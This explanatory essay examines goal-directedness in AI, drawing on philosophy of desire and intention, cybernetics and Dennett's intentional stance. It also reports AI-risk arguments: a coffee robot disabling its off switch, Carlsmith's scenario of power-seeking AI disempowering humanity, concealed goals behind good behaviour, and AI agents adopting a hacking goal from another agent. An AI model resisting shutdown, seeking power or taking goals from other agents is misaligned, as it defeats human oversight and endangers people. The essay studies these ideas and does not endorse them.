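# Goal-directedness in AI: how intelligence, intention and normative preferences relate

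## The argument from intelligence to dangerous goals

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends towards some outcome and adjusts as circumstances change. People are goal-directed in this sense, and some machines arguably are too. One of the main arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous depends on this notion. Roughly, the argument is that highly intelligent systems will act with intentions, that anything with intentions has preferences, and that preferences about the world give their holder reason to take control of parts of it. If the preferences are bad for people, the control will be too. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute every step, often using the same words in different senses.

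### A robot that fetches coffee

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a strong incentive, Russell writes, to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. This incentive follows from the task itself, even though nobody gave the robot a desire to survive.

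Perhaps this robot doesn't want the coffee. Its owner does, and the robot just carries out a procedure. Some machines plainly fit that description. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that the customer wants a clean floor, and they wrote a procedure that usually produces one, but if a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba smears it across the living room.

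This answer reflects a general view that a goal belongs only to the human operator, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as an old reflex. The paper gives the counterexample of a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, and no human had supplied it.

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a deliberately broad definition of wanting. An AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering the world towards some outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. Whether it feels anything is a separate matter. By this test, a robot wants coffee if it goes to the café across the street when it finds the kitchen machine broken. In *Computers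 Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow questions this step, asking whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

Others would require more than behaviour. They might look inside the robot for a state that represents coffee on the desk and helps select its movements. Or they might ask whether a robot that spills the cup has failed by some standard of its own as well as its owner's.

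How a robot chooses its actions affects what it might do when someone reaches for its off switch. If it only follows a fixed procedure that has no step for this, it will do nothing. A robot that compares the likely results of its actions might respond, but only if its model of the world includes the switch and the effect of pressing it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes between these two abilities. A system is capable of "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to plan how to reach its objectives, and then acts on the plan. It also has "strategic awareness" if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can plan but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

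### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, a belief's function is to match the world, while a desire's function is to get the world to match it. If the robot believes the kitchen is on the left when it is actually on the right, the belief should change. If the robot desires coffee on the desk and there is none, what is on the desk should change.

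An agent that desires something is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about. This is the action-based theory of desire, the most widely held one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to attention or to learning from reward. The choice of theory determines whether some machines have desires. The pleasure theory implies that a robot that feels nothing has no desires, while on the reward-learning theory a system could have desires even if it could neither feel nor move.

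An intention involves more commitment than a desire. Someone can want both to go out and to stay in, but once they intend to go out, they have settled the matter and start looking for their keys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future, the further aim with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others.

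Intentionality is different from intention, despite the similar spelling. Philosophers use the word to mean that a mental state is about something, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as its closest synonym. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, is of the mind as a bow that can aim at different targets. The belief that the coffee has gone cold has intentionality because it is about the coffee, but a person can hold it without intending to do anything. Intentions also have intentionality, as do hopes, fears and loves.

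The adjective "intentional" can refer to intentionality, the property of being about something, or to intention. Daniel Dennett used it in the first sense when he named the "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An "intentional action", by contrast, is one that somebody means to perform. If researchers find that a language model has internal states about cities or chessboards, they have learned something about its intentionality but not whether it intends anything, which is what the argument from intelligence to danger concerns.

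### Preferences, utility and policies

A preference ranks one option or outcome above another for some agent. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states. The idea survives in the term "revealed preference", which means a ranking inferred from what an agent picks. Most economists did not go as far as Samuelson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). If preferences are defined purely by behaviour, a single choice can hardly be a mistake, because the agent preferred whatever it picked.

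A normative preference is more demanding because it is a standard for its holder. It gives the holder reasons, and the holder's choices can fall short of it. Someone who would rather finish a thesis than watch television, but watches television all evening, has failed by their own standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives one account of where such standards come from, in which people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. On this account, a person's ranking of options is evidence of those deeper things and a stand-in for them.

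A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. Some preferences can't be represented this way. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Every working robot has a policy in this sense, even one that runs on a plain list of responses, so having a policy is no evidence of having a goal. *Math for AI safety* shows how the formal pieces fit together. An agent's world-model includes a transition rule, T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of the next state of the world given the present state and the agent's action. Once the policy is fixed, the world-model assigns a probability to every trajectory τ, that is, to every possible course of events,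 and the utility function scores each trajectory as u(τ). The expected utility of the policy is the sum of these scores, each weighted by its probability:

EU(policy) = Σ P(τ | policy) × u(τ)

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe the classical account of rationality in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025): an agent is rational if it acts as if it has beliefs and utilities and maximises expected utility. They add that there is broad agreement that agency involves more than this.

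In the coffee case, with invented numbers, the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. If it leaves the switch alone, someone turns the robot off one time in ten and otherwise it succeeds, so its expected utility is 0.9. If it can first disable the switch without a penalty, it always succeeds and its expected utility is 1, so it disables the switch. But this result depends on what the utility function contains. If tampering subtracts 0.5, disabling the switch yields only 0.5, and the robot does better by leaving it alone. Russell's own remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people value. Someone reaching for the switch is then evidence that the robot may be about to do something they would not want, so it does better by leaving the switch working.

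In this example, the coffee is the robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Reaching the kitchen and staying switched on are instrumental goals because the robot pursues them only to help with the coffee. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines instrumental goals as goals that are not valuable on their own.

### How a language model becomes an agent

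Engineers could write down a coffee robot's utility function, but nobody writes one for a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Such a model is a neural network, made of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers have it predict enormous quantities of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has learned a great deal about the world and how people write.

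Developers then post-train the model. They fine-tune it on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters like. For mathematics and code, it can come from checking whether the answer is right.

The result still only produces text when someone prompts it. To turn it into an agent, developers add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan ahead, use tools and act over many steps. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an early example, the inhabitants of a simulated town called Smallville. Each is a language model inside a larger program that has it observe, reflect and plan before it acts.

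The goal of such an agent could lie in the user's request, in the developers' standing instructions, or in whatever tendencies the rewards have left in the weights, and these may not agree. Good behaviour does not show which goal the agent has, because a system with some other objective might behave well to serve that objective. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats success at tasks as an increasingly weak signal of alignment as systems become more capable. It also describes the evidence that AI systems scheme deliberately as limited and hard to interpret. Some critics doubt that there are stable goals or beliefs to find. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reports their objection that a model's outputs may not reflect any lasting internal state that functions as a belief, along with the reply that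 this is largely an empirical matter.

### The four premises

With this vocabulary the argument looks as follows.

1. Sufficiently intelligent systems behave intentionally, in the sense that they act with intentions.
2. Whatever behaves intentionally has preferences that count as standards for it.
3. Those preferences concern the system's environment and give it reason to control that environment.
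4. Nothing guarantees that those preferences are good for humans.

The conclusion is that sufficiently intelligent systems may well have reason to control their environment in ways that are bad for humans.

Few authors state the whole chain in this form, but reconstructing it makes it easier to compare disputes that usually run separately. Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on premise 1, in the behavioural sense of wanting. They argue in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* that an AI that succeeds at hard and varied tasks will act as if it wants things, whether or not it resembles people, because success requires it. Premise 3 is related to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Premise 4 draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost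 any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. None of this requires a machine that hates anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets that idea aside as a distraction and presents the concern as conditional, so it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

Carlsmith's version has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness, and there are strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems then seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and this loss is an existential catastrophe.

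Carlsmith's argument differs from the four-premise chain in two ways. It does not have to claim that intelligence brings intentions with it, because people may deliberately build planners for their usefulness. It also has no counterpart to premise 2. Carlsmith needs only that a system does something close enough to planning for the same predictions to hold, whether or not its objectives are standards it could fail to live up to.

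### Three readings of each premise

Each premise has a modest version, a sweeping version, and an intermediate version about the systems people are likely to build.

| Premise | Weak: possible | Middle: likely under present training | Strong: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence and intention | An intelligent system could act with intentions | Sufficiently intelligent systems from present training will probably act with intentions | Nothing could be that intelligent without acting with intentions |
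| 2. Intention and standards | A system with intentions could have preferences that are standards for it | Trained systems with intentions will probably have such preferences | Acting with intentions always involves such preferences |
| 3. Preferences and control | Such preferences could give reason to control the environment | In trained systems they probably will | They must, whatever their content |
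| 4. Preferences and human good | Such preferences could be bad for humans | In at least some of the systems people deploy, they probably will be | They must be |

An argument for risk needs only the middle column. A coherent description of a brilliant system that answers questions and intends nothing would refute the strong reading of premise 1. It would not refute the middle reading, because developers may still train other kinds of systems. The weak column is not enough to support the argument, because it establishes only that a disaster is conceivable.

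The readings also require different evidence. One coherent example is enough to support the weak reading. The strong reading requires an argument from the nature of intelligence or intention, while the middle reading depends on facts about training methods and the systems they produce.

As worded, Premise 4 is only the weak claim that there is no guarantee. Anyone who wants to conclude that the danger is likely has to defend a stronger claim about what training produces.

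Even if each premise is likely, the conclusion may not be. The probability that all four premises hold is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each premise has a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 41 per cent. Carlsmith uses this method for his six premises. In April 2021 he estimated a probability of roughly 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he revised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

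The words must also keep the same meaning in every premise. Suppose someone grants premise 1 because the robot goes to the café when the kitchen machine is broken. They have granted that the robot wants coffee in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Premise 2 is about whether the robot fails by a standard of its own when it spills the cup, and they have not yet granted that it does.

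## Goal-directedness without a mind: thermostats, missiles and organisms

A homing missile turns when its target turns. We can tell what it is steering towards without supposing that it has beliefs about the target or wants to hit it. Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have tried to define goal-directedness using only a system's behaviour or the arrangement of its parts. If such a definition works, it is easy to show that many machines are goal-directed, perhaps too easy for the result to lend premise 1 much support.

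### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a system reducing the gap between the current state and a target.

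In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned this idea into a classification. An object's behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as aiming at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event, such as a torpedo seeking its target. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, even though its designer had a purpose, because the clock does not move towards a final condition. A gun's behaviour is not purposeful either, because someone can just as well fire it at random.

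Reaching a goal, on this account, requires signals from it. A striking snake gets its signal before it moves, because the strike is too fast to correct. The torpedo gets signals all the way, and its remaining error controls what it does next. This is negative feedback. In an idealised thermostat that controls both heating and cooling, each correction is some multiple k of the remaining error, so that

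next error = (1 − k) × present error

Suppose the goal is 20 degrees and the room is at 17. With k = 0.5, the error shrinks from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75, towards zero. With k = 2.5, it goes from 3 to −4.5 to 6.75, and the temperature swings further from the goal each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard and finally misses. They compare this to what happens in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

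The three authors admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, since it depends on how someone may interpret the behaviour. They kept it because they thought the concept was too useful to give up.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers, among them Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to say more exactly what pattern of behaviour an observer should look for. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) summarises their answer. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it compensates for some range of disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. For example, a falcon can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and it changes its flight if the prey moves.

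These definitions deliberately leave out the designer's intentions, because explaining a machine's goal by its designer's intention would explain one kind of purpose by another. A system that came together by accident could therefore have a goal, and a machine's goal could differ from the one its designer had in mind. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 example of a weapon whose construction directs it at innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. These accounts therefore don't support the view that a machine's goal is always its operator's.

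The two definitions apply to four simple systems as follows.

| System | Outcome | Plasticity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Rest at the bottom | Gets there from any point on the side | Rolls back after a push |
| Thermostat and heater | Room at 20 degrees | Gets there from many lower temperatures | Heats for longer if someone opens a window |
| Homing missile | Contact with the target | Gets there from many launch positions | Turns when the target turns |
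| Bacterium | Water with more oxygen | Gets there from many places | Changes course if the oxygen moves |

All four pass, including the ball, and almost nobody wants to say that a ball in a bowl has a goal.

### Trying to exclude the ball

Nagel saw that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent, and that if they all count as goal-directed, the term no longer distinguishes anything. He proposed to exclude simple cases by also requiring that independent variables govern the system. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several versions of this condition and finds that each one either includes something like a pendulum or excludes something that plainly has a goal.

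If any two independent variables are enough to make a system goal-directed, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length varies with temperature, which is independent of gravity. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but not a steel one with a magnet underneath. Also requiring the forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes Nagel's own standard example too, the system that keeps the water content of mammals' blood near 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and each responds to the state of the blood without coordinating with the other.

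In his last version, Nagel requires the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the system's own structure, not just from the laws of nature. A steam engine with a governor, a device that regulates its speed, meets this condition because the engine stops correcting itself if someone disconnects the governor. Bedau replies that the same is true of the ball, which no longer rolls back if someone smashes the bowl.

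Bedau also rejects the view that a system has a goal only if some observer takes an interest in the state it tends towards. There are presumably undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. Nagel was less sure that the distinction between goal-directed systems and others is objective. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he recalls that physicists before Newton thought of falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he leaves open whether the modern distinction always has a better basis. In the debate about AI, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

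Energy supply is another way to distinguish goal-directed systems from others. The 1943 classification excludes the ball at the first step because the ball does not supply the energy for its own movement. But by the same rule a soaring bird is passive, since the air does the work, even though the bird may well be looking for prey. Francis Heylighen similarly restricts goals to systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that need a continuing flow of energy to stay as they are. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated patterns, describes this restriction and also considers a graded alternative. Every stable state has a basin, the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. The shape of the basin might measure how goal-directed the system is, but this is still an open question.

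Bedau argues that the approach fails because it leaves out value. If he is right, someone who wants to know whether an AI system has goals would have to ask what is good for it, which is much harder to establish than whether it recovers from disturbances. The easier option is to count the ball as goal-directed and accept that goal-directedness in this sense is nothing special.

### Goals that are never reached

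A salmon returning to the stream where it hatched may still be trying to get there even if the stream has dried up. Okasha (2022) uses this case in *Goal Attributions in Biology* to argue against defining goals by feedback alone, because no signals can come from a stream that no longer exists.

Plasticity and persistence are also hard to apply to systems that rarely or never succeed, because an observer establishes both by watching a system succeed from different starting points and despite obstacles. The machine that keeps overshooting the light seems to have a goal, but it is hard to say how its behaviour differs from that of a machine without one.

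Failure also makes it hard to tell which goal a system has. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. It could be waiting for a mouse, but its behaviour so far is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. A natural answer is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. If it would catch the mouse, adjusting to whatever the mouse did, then it is after a mouse.

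Tugby argues that this answer has the same problems as defining dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain conditions. Suppose the cat's owner will offer it salmon the moment a mouse appears. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so it does not meet the condition, even though it was waiting for a mouse all along. Philosophers call this a "fink", after an imaginary device that cuts the power to a live wire as soon as a conductor touches it.

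The definition could require that the cat keep the relevant psychological and physical properties long enough to make the catch. This handles the salmon case but not outside interference. A bird of prey might be trying to kill but only ever wound its prey, because the prey's shadows disorient the bird. The condition can also be true when the animal doesn't have the goal. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go after that too, but it was not crouching there for cream.

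The condition "provided nothing gets in the way" is hard to add without making the definition empty. A full list of possible obstacles might never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition amounts to the tautology that the outcome would occur unless it didn't.

Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such definition could succeed, but suggests reversing the order of explanation. Many philosophers now think of a disposition as a real property, or "power", that makes the statements about what would happen true. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, a system could have a power directed at some outcome even if the outcome never comes about, and the power would count as goal-directed if it were plastic and persistent enough. This explains how a system can have a goal that it could reach but doesn't. Tugby is less certain that it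 covers impossible goals, such as finding the largest prime number, because it is odd to say that anything has the power to do the impossible.

On this view, there is a fact about what the cat is waiting for, but the view gives us no new way to discover it. Discovering the goal is the more pressing problem with AI systems, because a model's good behaviour in tests is consistent with many possible goals, as the cat's crouching is.

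### Three ways biologists attribute goals

Okasha thinks the underlying problem is that a system's behaviour is compatible with many different goals, and that it would be better to look inside the system. A tadpole turning into a frog and a salmon finding its stream both reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but understanding how one process works doesn't help a biologist understand the other. Perhaps people group them together only because both resemble the conscious pursuit of a goal.

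The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed that goal-directed processes share an evolved program, mainly in the genes, that encodes the endpoint. Okasha considers this at best a metaphor, because genes respond to their surroundings and do not simply carry out instructions. A better candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to cause the process. The system could compare this state with its actual situation and then change the situation. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how very simple systems could literally represent anything, and Okasha grants that the idea may not cover everything biologists have called goal-directed. If it does not, Okasha concludes, the things people have called goal-directed may have no common nature.

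Researchers who study animal minds use the term more strictly, for behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire. Okasha thinks some of these attributions to animals are probably true, since humans have such states and other animals have similar brains and a common ancestry with us. But clever behaviour is unreliable evidence of beliefs and desires. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and appear to plan the route in advance, but experiments show that they follow a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines they see.

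Evolutionary biologists also write as if organisms had goals when they explain what a trait is for. For example, they say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead, though no bee actually wants this. Okasha argues that this way of writing is useful, provided the organism's traits all serve one overall end. An ant infected with a certain parasite doesn't meet this condition. It forages for its own benefit, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the parasite to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treats the ant as a single agent will not understand its behavior.

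A behaviour's evolutionary function can differ from the cue that guides it. Some plankton move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. They respond to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. Similarly, training favours whatever earns reward, but an AI system might learn to follow a cue that merely accompanied the reward.

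### Measuring goal-directedness in AI

Researchers in AI alignment usually want a more demanding concept, because nobody is afraid of a thermostat. Their writings contain five recurring requirements:

- **Restricted goals.** Not every utility function can count as a goal. Any behaviour at all maximises some function, for example one that gives 1 to exactly the history that takes place and 0 to all others.
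- **Explainability.** Describing the system by its goal should predict its behaviour more accurately or more cheaply than describing its mechanism, and increasingly so as the system becomes more goal-directed.
- **Generalisation.** The system should adapt to changes in its environment and go on pursuing the goal.
- **Far-sightedness.** A more goal-directed system should take account of consequences further in the future.
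- **Competence.** The system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should pursue it.

A thermostat does badly by this standard because it copes with only a narrow range of changes and does not look ahead. Far-sightedness is a requirement found mostly in the AI literature, and a psychologist would call an animal goal-directed even if it considered only the next few seconds. Far-sightedness is on the list because several of the dangers that worry AI researchers arise only when a system plans over long periods. Efficiency is also a doubtful requirement. Some researchers have proposed systems that choose at random from, say, the best 5 per cent of actions, in the hope that they will achieve the goal without going to extremes. Such a system is less efficient than one that always picks the best action, but it is not obviously less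 goal-directed.

Some researchers also object to how the list was made. It collects what researchers already tend to say, but these critics would rather start from the arguments about AI risk, look for a sense of "goal-directed" that makes those arguments work, and reject the arguments if there isn't one.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency, alongside autonomy (starting to act without a prompt, and learning), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. ChatGPT by itself lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy. Scaffolding can increase both without necessarily changing the model's goals, if it has any.

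For the minimal level of goal-directedness, Dung adopts Dennett's test that a system has a goal if attributing one helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria and chess programs pass this test. Tables fail it, and so do pocket calculators, which don't continuously seek out or maintain any state. Dung thinks that sufficiently complex language models also pass, with accurate text prediction as their goal.

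The higher level is about how a system selects its actions. The system must represent how valuable each outcome is separately from how likely each action is to bring it about, and then choose the action with the highest expected value.

A system that acts from habit has learned only which actions tend to work in which situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat gets food nine times in ten when it presses a lever. If food is worth 1 to the rat, pressing is worth 0.9. An experimenter then makes the food repellent, so that it is worth −1. A rat that calculates expected values will now value pressing at −0.9 and stop at once, while a rat that has only stored the 0.9 will keep pressing until it learns a new value from experience.

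Psychologists run this experiment, which they call reward devaluation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a version in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, this is evidence that it represents the water as a goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson also requires that the animal can learn that a different action has started to produce the food, and he argues that rats meet both requirements. Okasha finds the second requirement too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn about causes in this way.

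Devaluation changes the world and observes the effect on behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes using interventions, to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. The proposal is meant to apply to everything from simple physical systems to language models. A thermostat stores its goal in the sense that its setting is a separate part. If someone turns it from 20 to 18 degrees, the same machinery then steers the room to 18. A ball in a bowl has no such part, so nobody can change where it comes to rest without tilting or reshaping the bowl. But the thermostat doesn't stabilise its goal, because it does nothing to restore its old setting after a change, and a system that did would be much harder to correct.

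The test is promising for AI because researchers can apply it without waiting for the system to succeed or fail, but they must find the relevant state among the billions of weights and activations of a neural network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* begins this work by combining behavioural tests with analysis of a model's internal representations, although only for an agent that moves around a small grid.

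On most of these accounts, goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Tugby notes that dispositions come in degrees, so a dispositional account can easily allow for this, and McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, argue against a sharp division between systems that have goals and systems that do not. Even a thermostat has a goal at the low end of the scale, and so do many AI systems already in use. Anyone who denies that machines can have goals must therefore have something stronger in mind, perhaps a settled plan or a reason for acting. Feedback, persistence and plasticity provide neither. A missile that misses has failed to reach its target, but nothing in these accounts gives it a reason to hit the target or makes the miss a mistake by any standard of its own.

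## Treating a system as an agent, and measuring how well that works

Definitions based on feedback and persistence leave out beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett includes them, but as tools for prediction. Roughly, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does. This idea has had a large influence on AI research because it replaces a question about minds with one researchers know how to measure, which is how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour. It also makes premise 1 easier to defend, at least in one sense of "intention", because an observer may be able to predict a very capable system only by asking what would best serve its goals.

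### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the observer works out the move from the state of every component and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the observer assumes that each part works as designed and predicts the move by following the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the observer ignores the circuits and the code, and supposes that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and certain information about the board. They then predict that it will make the most rational move given those goals and that information.

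According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complex in 1971 for their designers to predict their moves from the code. A player could refuse on principle to treat the machine as rational, but would then lose to it. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can treat the machine as an agent when playing against it, as a designed system when rewriting the program, and as a physical object when repairing it.

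The method works on animals too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, almost anyone can predict where it will go, even with no knowledge of experiments on mice. Dennett also uses a mouse to show why descriptions of bodily movement predict behavior less well. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar for food, and the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away. A law connecting the stimulus to those movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose into the air. An observer who thinks the mouse wants food will expect it to take a fifth step.

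In 1971 Dennett thought it was misplaced to doubt whether the mouse really has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether the observer speaks of beliefs or of stored information. His later essay *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a particular belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a particular virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether they have style or talent.

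Interpretationism can still hold that some interpretations are better than others. In the same essay, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett compares an ordinary person with a Martian who can chart all of people's physical movements but knows nothing of beliefs and desires. If a woman promises to be home for dinner, her family can predict that she will be there, whether she drives, takes the bus, or walks because the car has broken down. The Martian can calculate each route, but it would seem a miracle to him that they all end at the dinner table. The pattern is real, although only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires will notice it.

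Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed related views in the 1970s. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. To work out what the speaker's words mean, the interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes, but finding that out requires understanding the words. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person and wants to derive the person's beliefs and desires from those facts. For Lewis, the right assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that best satisfies several constraints, including that the beliefs are reasonable given the person's experience and that the actions make sense given the beliefs and desires. Davidson and Lewis put more weight than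 Dennett does on making sense of a whole person, and less on predicting what the person will do next. But all three tie having beliefs to being at least roughly rational.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

People are often not rational. Dennett wrote that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or wanted something else, and question their rationality only later. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, replies with the example of a boy who gives the wrong change at a lemonade stand. We conclude that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is out to steal two cents. But a perfectly rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't be bad at sums, and the intentional stance in its pure form can't describe the boy.

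Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings: a hard line that keeps the ideal of perfect rationality and explains lapses from the design stance, and a soft line that allows for a range of imperfect agents with specified weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Dennett had doubts about the soft line and compared it to a chess rule permitting a certain number of illegal moves. Stich prefers the soft line but would drop the ideal of rationality altogether. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, so we easily understand mistakes we might have made and struggle with those we can't imagine making. If that is right, the method should work less well on an AI system whose mistakes are unlike human ones.

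Dennett also argued that natural selection produces creatures with mostly true beliefs. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs. An animal that avoids every food similar to one that once made it ill will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may outlive better-informed rivals.

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that prediction requires assuming rationality. If a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, an opponent can exploit this without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. Everybody can predict that the Moon will look larger to their friends when it is near the horizon, though psychologists don't agree on why. These predictions need only a reliable connection, rational or not, between one mental state and another or between a mental state and behaviour.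 And if people usually do draw the obvious conclusion from their beliefs, then the claim that they are fairly rational is true, and there is no need to call it an interpretation.

These objections are only a minor problem for the intentional stance as a method, because an observer can add the player's weakness for knight forks to the description and make better predictions. They are a more serious problem for the idea that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Dennett conceded that it would upset our view of people if some of them turned out to be organic puppets that Martians control remotely. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If we would still stop crediting them with beliefs of their own, we must care about what produces behaviour when we attribute beliefs.

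### Descriptions that earn nothing

The stance may also be too easy to adopt. If someone describes a stone on a desk as wanting to stay where it is and believing that keeping still is the best way to do so, the stone's behavior counts as perfectly rational.

Dennett's answer, in a passage that Stich quotes, is to reserve the term "intentional system" for systems whose behaviour is "most efficiently predicted" from the intentional stance. The stone doesn't qualify, because its weight and the friction of the desk are enough to predict that it will stay put. A thermostat is a less clear case. In Philosophy Now, Dennett says that one can treat it as wanting a certain temperature and updating its belief about the current one. But anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict it just as well from its design. Nobody has an easier way to predict what a good chess program will do than the intentional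 stance.

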